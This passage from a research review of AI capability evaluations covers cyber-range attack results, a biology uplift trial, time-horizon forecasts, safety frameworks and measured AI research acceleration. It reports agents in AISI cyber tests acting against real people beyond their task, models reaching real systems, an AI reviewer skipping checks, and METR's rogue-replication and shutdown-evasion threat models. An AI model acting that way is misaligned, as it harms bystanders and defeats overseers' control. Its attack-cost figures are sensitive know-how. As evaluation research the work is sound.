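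In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

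| Range | Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
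| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded at The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which is a failure by a 50% threshold. But at a 30% success rate, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. Because the model was tested only ten times, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The three successes were still a useful early warning, because a later version of the model passed 50% within weeks.

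By December, the one-success argument was no longer needed to show that the best models could do this kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra had completed Zero Energy twelve times in a row, which implies a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 per run, an agent that succeeded only 5% of the time would need 20 runs on average to succeed once, at a total cost of about $3,400. According to Constantin, AISI sees these results as evidence for OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" in cyber capability, although OpenAI's definition of that level doesn't specify a success rate.

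The ranges are easier than many real targets because they do less to stop an attacker who has been detected. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI responding to incidents. In the April test, AISI didn't penalise models for actions that would set off security alerts. The results therefore help estimate an attacker's chance of success per attempt, but not the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker stopped.

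Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a mistake in setting up Zero Energy gave them a better starting position than intended. The simulated company was small and had no real users. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

A different set of tests, which the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI, shows how far a model's average success rate can be from its chance of succeeding at least once. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. That second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try again than to an employer who needs dependable work.

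Retries have limits here too. On Irregular's collection of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra's success rate on evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. If that pattern holds outside the tests, newer agents may succeed more often without being much better at avoiding detection.

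### Cyber time horizons

AISI also calculates time horizons for shorter, self-contained cyber tasks, and reports them at 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both the 50% and 80% horizons. In February 2026, it estimated that the best 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

*AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, an article on the news site The Decoder, describes a separate study by Lyptus Research that used METR's method and ten professional security experts. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours, and the doubling time since 2024 was 5.7 months. The two groups used different tasks, so dividing one group's 50% horizon by the other's 80% horizon would not give a meaningful ratio.

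An 80% threshold is useful for tracking how independently agents can work, but it can miss abilities that are dangerous when attempts can be repeated. Testers also need fewer very long tasks to measure it than to measure a lower threshold. Even so, AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so AISI could no longer tell at what task length either model's success rate would start to fall.

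These figures also depend on how much computation the tester allows. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without a limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the computing budget, with no plateau observed. An attacker with more money can therefore make more attempts and have a higher chance of success on each one.

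### What attackers have done so far

An agent can make attacks more common without completing one by itself. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that tests built around full-task success have an "autonomy-first bias". If AI makes the hardest parts of an attack easy, people can attack many targets that were previously not worth the effort, even if they still do some of the work themselves.

Evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) fits this argument. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Two months later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It said AI had made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to operate, but that none of the weaknesses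 they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers seem to be gaining more from volume than from rare skill. This is weak evidence about catastrophic attacks, which may need many stages to succeed against well-defended targets.

The NCSC partly blamed cheap, capable open models. Someone who runs a downloaded model can keep retrying after failures without its developer noticing and closing their account. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model released in July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, seven independent attempts would give it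 a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the best evidence is about how much AI helps a person, rather than whether an AI agent can complete the task itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the process of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without their safety filters.

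Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The 5.2% measures something different from the 5% in the earlier example. It is the share of people who succeeded after as many tries as they could fit into eight weeks, so another "attempt" means another person and another 156 hours in a laboratory. People also did all the physical work, so the figure isn't an agent's success rate.

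The formula gives twenty novices with AI a 66% chance that at least one completes the sequence, and twenty novices without AI a 74% chance. A low success rate can therefore matter even when AI has contributed nothing, so assessing the risk from AI requires comparing novices who have it with novices who don't.

That comparison is imprecise because so few people finished. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled results from all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.3, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.35. At the top of that range, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 15%. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on these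 novices, but not against a modest one.

The results on partial progress are slightly more worrying. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without. Across the trial, the AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. If AI mainly gets people past the early steps, more time or a second helper with different skills could turn some of that progress into success, though Hong and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

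The trial was also easier than a real attempt to cause harm. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and split it into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. The trial may underestimate the risk in other respects. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

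The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and a similar result in cybersecurity went out of date quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which novices and people with technical backgrounds struggled with hard hacking challenges, despite having eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. According to RAND, people without cyber expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents. Laboratory work may change more slowly, because an agent on a laptop can't handle cells. But a trial of chatbots is weak evidence of what novices or trained biologists could do with a late-2026 agent that plans the work and checks each result.

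### Trusting an agent too soon

Agents can also cause serious accidental harm if people give them consequential work before they are reliable enough. Even a success rate well above 80% can be a poor guide to this danger, because minor and catastrophic failures lower it equally.

Suppose one agent fails at 5% of its tasks and each failure takes an hour to fix. A second agent fails at only 0.1%, but one in ten of its failures takes 100,000 hours to fix, perhaps because it destroys a company's records. The second agent has a much better success rate, but its expected loss is 10 hours per task, compared with 3 minutes for the first.

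An ordinary test probably wouldn't reveal the second agent's severe failure, which happens once in 10,000 tasks. If METR ran each of its 228 tasks six times, it would have only a 13% chance of seeing it. Testers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. They could also miss harm that an agent does on the way to a correct result, since the run would still count as a success.

In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to match the tools an attacker would have, and that they misused it in a small number of runs. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". Those few runs would hardly have changed an average success rate, but they led AISI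 to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed how it designs the tests.

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly using basic methods. These cases show that an agent can cause harm outside its task while its operators are watching for something else. But they happened in tests of hacking ability, so they don't show how often an agent would do something similar in an office.

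A good average can make such failures more dangerous by encouraging people to stop checking. Lijo's AI reviewer skipped most of its checks when told that errors were rare, and a manager who has seen an agent succeed hundreds of times may do the same. The number of tasks also matters. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks will probably never affect someone who delegates one task a day, but a company that runs a million a day should expect a hundred such failures daily.

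### Forecasting rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures too rare to show up in a test. Testers usually record only whether a model's answer to each question is harmful. These researchers instead estimated the probability that each question would produce a harmful answer, even where that probability was tiny.

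They found that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of questions grows. If *p* is the probability for the most dangerous question in a set of *n*, then −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with ln *n*. Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions. At 100,000 questions it would be about 1.8, so the most dangerous question should produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

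Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then compared its predictions with results from a much larger set of questions. The questions asked Claude models from 2024 for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, their predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of test size and model, the figure was 72%. An estimate that is too low gives a developer false confidence, and their method gave one in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline method.

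An error of a factor of ten is large when a single failure could be catastrophic. The forecasts are also sensitive to which questions happen to be in the small test, and they assume that users will ask similar questions later. That assumption would fail if an attacker found a new approach or a business gave an agent a new kind of work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) addresses the same problem by instead imitating the conditions in which people will use a model.

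Rare failures are harder to measure on long tasks. Jones and colleagues could often calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, without generating thousands of answers. For an agent that works for 15 hours, the probability of a severe failure depends on everything it does and on how its surroundings respond, so testers would have to repeat the whole run many times. Looking for a one-in-10,000 failure on a single task would take 30,000 runs, which at $168 each would cost about $5 million.

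## Which thresholds forecasters and safety frameworks use

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster chooses a success rate, picks a task length that would mark some milestone, counts the doublings still needed, and allows for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the waiting time is:

*D* × log₂(*M* / *h*) + *g*

Here *h* is today's horizon at the chosen success rate, *M* the milestone's task length, *D* the doubling time and *g* the extra time allowed for real work.

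The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which has horizons of 12 hours at a 50% success rate and 70 minutes at 80%. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000. The fourth column makes the allowance for real work by shortening the horizon, which has the same effect as adding time.

| Success rate | Milestone | Doubling time | Horizon on real work | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
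| 50% | Working month | 4 months | Same as benchmark | May 2027 |
| 80% | Working month | 4 months | Same as benchmark | June 2028 |
| 50% | Working year | 4 months | Same as benchmark | July 2028 |
| 50% | Working month | 7 months | Same as benchmark | April 2028 |
| 50% | Working month | 4 months | A tenth of benchmark | June 2028 |
| 80% | Working year | 7 months | A tenth of benchmark | April 2034 |

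Raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% makes the starting horizon about ten times shorter. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the milestone arrives about 13 months later if each doubling takes four months, or about 23 months later if each takes seven. The delay doesn't depend on how distant the milestone is.

Two forecasters can also describe the same level of ability with different success rates if they use different task lengths. For example, if an agent's 50% horizon is ten times its 80% horizon, an agent that succeeds at 80% of one-month tasks also succeeds at half of ten-month tasks.

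### The choices behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the dates behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Its milestone was a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 such agents for every human research engineer, with each agent finishing its tasks in a thirtieth of the time.

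Jurkovic and Lifland chose an 80% success rate and started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central estimate of the task length required was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, 80 times as long.

Lifland's ten-year figure is 20 times the estimate of six months for tasks a company actually has, timed with the best people under strong incentives. The increase accounts for METR's tasks being easier than real work and its baseliners being slower than those people.

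The disagreement over task length matters less than one would expect, because both forecasters gave a 40 to 45% chance that doublings would get faster. In that case, they assumed each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Doublings might get faster because, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one day to two, and the same might be true of AI. The table gives the dates that follow from their central estimates alone, counting from March 2025.

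| | Jurkovic: 1.5 months | Lifland: 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Steady doubling every 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling 10% faster than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The two thresholds are reached 28 months apart if doubling is steady, but only about eight months apart if it accelerates. On the accelerating path, infinitely many doublings would take 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite in December 2028 and any required task length would be reached by then. Much of the effect that readers might attribute to the 80% threshold therefore comes from the assumed shape of the trend. METR's data are too noisy to confirm or rule out an accelerating path.

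Lifland and Jurkovic tried a second method that relies less on horizons. It starts when AI nearly masters RE-Bench, METR's machine learning tasks, and then adds up the time needed to cross each remaining gap. These gaps include reaching one-month tasks at 80% success, handling very large programs, working without ready-made tests, and running several connected projects at once. Lifland's central estimates add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace, Jurkovic's to about 33, and those of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to 75. The largest disagreement was over working without ready-made tests, which Jurkovic put at 3 months and FutureSearch at 18.

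After allowing for everything else they could think of, Jurkovic's median forecast was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. In December 2025, the forecasters disclosed a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the interim. The error had moved the model's median by about nine months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon instead of its 80% horizon would have moved it by roughly as much.

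The same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this model that month. The new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Its milestone is an "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software.

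By April 2026, forecast timelines were getting shorter again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut the 80% horizon he thought it required from three years to one. At the group's new doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, that cut alone brings the forecast forward by six or seven months, although no measurement can show whether one year or three is right.

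### Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts

Greenblatt used both success rates in August 2025. Starting from GPT-5 and assuming a doubling time of 170 days, he expected a 50% horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028 and 80% success on one-month tasks in about four years. The formula gives about the same dates, since two working weeks are 5.1 doublings from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and a working month is 8.7 doublings from its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. His date for one-month tasks would have been about 14 months earlier if he had required only 50% success.

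He chose the month-long milestone because he thought AI might then start to speed up AI research substantially. He guessed that automating all research engineering would take around two more years after that milestone, and automating the rest of AI research another 3 to 18 months. He put the chance of full automation at 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033.

Whether his trend held depends on the success-rate threshold. On METR's enlarged suite, before the March 2026 correction, the 80% horizon roughly doubled in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, very close to his forecast. The 50% horizon quadrupled over the same period, which makes his forecast look far too cautious. But Opus 4.6's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer, so we can't tell from this one comparison which trend was the better guide.

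Greenblatt later found that he had also misjudged how much the time horizon depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on easily checked software projects as on METR's suite. He had expected it to be four times as long. If horizons double every four months, a 20-fold difference equals about 17 months of progress, more than the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6.

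Cotra forecast the length of the time horizon rather than the date of a milestone, so she did not have to decide what length counts. In March 2026 she raised her end-of-year forecast for the 50% horizon from 24 hours to over 100 hours. In January she had given only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably, so it seemed implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

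Going from 12 hours in February to 100 hours by the end of December takes just over three doublings, or one every three and a half months. This is close to the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's November update, so her March figure looks much better than her January one.

Greenblatt and Cotra both doubt that time horizons will stay meaningful for much longer. Greenblatt expected them to stop having a clear interpretation beyond one-month tasks at an 80% success rate, and Cotra thinks most longer projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. If they are right, then at the one-year and ten-year horizons required for an automated or superhuman coder, a horizon is no longer a very informative measure of what an agent can do.

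### Why forecasters choose 50 or 80 percent

Forecasters who want to follow the trend have good reason to use 50%, because METR measures that horizon most accurately. Forecasts of full automation tend to use 80%, because at 50% a company would still need engineers to check and redo half the work. Even 80% is a compromise, since a company that ran agents unchecked would need far higher reliability on some tasks, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon. Lifland's ten-year requirement partly makes up for this by using very long tasks instead of higher reliability.

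A claim that an agent can replace a worker is stronger if it holds at an 80% success rate than at 50%. For claims that an agent can't do something dangerous, the 50% threshold is more cautious, because the 50% horizon is longer and so more likely to exceed a given limit. An even lower threshold would be justified if an attacker needs only one success.

### Where METR saw no danger yet

METR made this kind of safety argument in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's November 2025 model. It examined two developments that it considers precursors to AI taking control from people. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as productive. The other was rogue replication, for which an AI would have to obtain computers and money by itself and evade attempts to shut it down.

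Since both could happen inside a company before any release, METR tried to set an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models would be six months later. It resampled its data many times, extrapolated the trend in each sample, and took a result that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had models this capable some time before releasing them. This gave a worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours.

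METR judged a 50% horizon of up to 20 hours to be too short for either danger, without predicting catastrophe above that level. Agents with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half of tasks longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game just by playing it. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so these agents would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

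METR explained why reliability matters for the tenfold speedup. If reading and correcting an agent's code takes a person more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, the speedup can't reach ten even if the agent writes instantly. So a tenfold speedup would probably need nearly full automation of engineering with very little oversight. An AI hiding from the police or fraud investigators would also need to be reliable, since the people looking for it would exploit its mistakes. METR also noted that agents that solved hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

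The wide margin made the conclusion robust. METR's estimate for the model itself rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating as success, but both figures were still far below 20 hours. However, the argument depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide its reasoning.

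The margin almost disappeared within months. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was above the worst case it had calculated for OpenAI in April, and its corrected estimate was only just below that worst case. METR's suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its measurements could no longer establish that a model passed a 20-hour test.

### What the companies' frameworks ask

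AI companies publish frameworks listing the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. The thresholds described here don't use time horizons or specify a success rate.

OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5 describes a model at the framework's High level for biological and chemical risk as one that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI doesn't specify how many novices would have to succeed, or by how much the model would have to improve their chances. For example, the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were compatible with AI raising novices' success from about 7% to 15%, and OpenAI's wording leaves open whether an increase of that size is "meaningful". OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. An imprecise threshold makes it easier for a company to be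 cautious in this way, but it would also make it easier to decide that a model is below the threshold.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, asks about effects instead of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress when two things hold:

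- It observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research.
- AI's automation of research could plausibly be the reason, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

An agent counts towards this threshold only if it speeds up research, whatever its success rate, so one that fails half its tasks can count if researchers still get more done with it. This avoids having to guess how the effort of checking, the choice of tasks and human help affect the amount of useful work that a given success rate produces. The drawback is that a speedup can only be observed after it has happened. The framework partly deals with this by including progress that Anthropic expects, but this requires a forecast, and forecasters have mostly gone back to capability trends to make one.

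A threshold of exactly two is also hard to apply when the speedup is so uncertain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in an August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that it might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

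METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because the threshold, a doubled pace, is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives.

### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

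METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company, interviews with about fifteen employees, and data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

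The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
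| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and overstate the doubling, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The comparison also treats a point gained on the index in 2026 as equal to one gained in 2024, which nobody can check directly.

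Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks unreleased internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. He points out that one could argue for that view from public models alone.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

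Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk and to list what it could not discuss, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate deserves some weight because it comes from people who saw the data and took no payment from Anthropic, but the public case for a factor of two may be weaker than the private one.

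Cotra, who took no part in her colleagues' assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The published data fit either statement because the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

### Can research speed up before agents are reliable?

If METR is right, the pace of research doubled while agents were still unreliable on long tasks. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown from 70 minutes in February 2026 to about six hours by October. Greenblatt had expected substantial acceleration at a horizon of around a month, which is nearly 30 times longer. Anthropic's unreleased models would have had to be almost a year and a half ahead of the public trend to reach that horizon by October.

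In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had objected that the report's argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. If the acceleration is real, a framework with a threshold of 80% success on month-long tasks would have missed it.

But low reliability can't explain a doubling by itself, because doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling what researchers get done. Models improve partly through more training compute and partly through better methods. If each contributes half and compute grows no faster than before, methods must advance three times as fast to double overall progress, or two and a half times as fast if methods contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

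Better methods, in turn, require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, producing two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so she raises her estimate to around ten times the labour. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

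A year earlier, METR had named the same tenfold speedup of researchers as a precursor to AI taking control, and had thought such a speedup would require nearly full automation with minimal oversight. Either Anthropic's agents now do much of their engineering with little checking, or the labour gain is much smaller than Cotra calculates.

In the earlier delegation example, an agent with a 50% success rate cut the average time for an eight-hour task to 5.75 hours, a labour gain of 1.4 times. In Cotra's model, if methods contribute half of progress, that gain speeds up overall progress by only about 9%. Even an agent that never failed would speed up progress by less than 60%, because briefing and checking would still take time. Doubling the speed of progress depends on quick checking at least as much as on a high success rate. Checking may be quick in AI research, since a computer can score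 many experiments automatically.

Other estimates of the labour gain are much lower than ten, though most are older. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median gain respondents reported in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR saw reasons to suspect that even this was too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold gain of the kind Cotra has in mind very unlikely. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him, and lines of code are an especially doubtful measure when AI writes them.

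Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer if the acceleration is real, but he is less sure that progress would keep accelerating after that. Labour has grown much faster than compute without research stalling, which contradicts the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck. But a shortage of compute could slow research later, when there is far more labour for each experiment. Some improvements in methods may also work only in larger models, so progress would have to wait for larger training runs.

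He also attributes some of the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a time, rather than to AI labour. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against these objections, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The AI Futures Project gave the assessment more weight than Davidson did. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 80% of the extra pace of 0.9 to AI, which makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model. All of the forecasters now think that an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody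 deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029.

None of the methods they list extrapolates a time horizon. One extends the trend in AI's judgment about which research to pursue and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the labour gains that staff report and gives mid-2028. A third extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated and gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to paths on which AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, gives February 2027.

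These methods don't require choosing a success rate and task length to mark the milestone, but they depend on other choices that are just as hard to test. The labour forecast relies on staff judging their own productivity, and the earliest date relies on a figure of 1.7 that could be close to 1.2 if METR's lower estimate of the pace is right.
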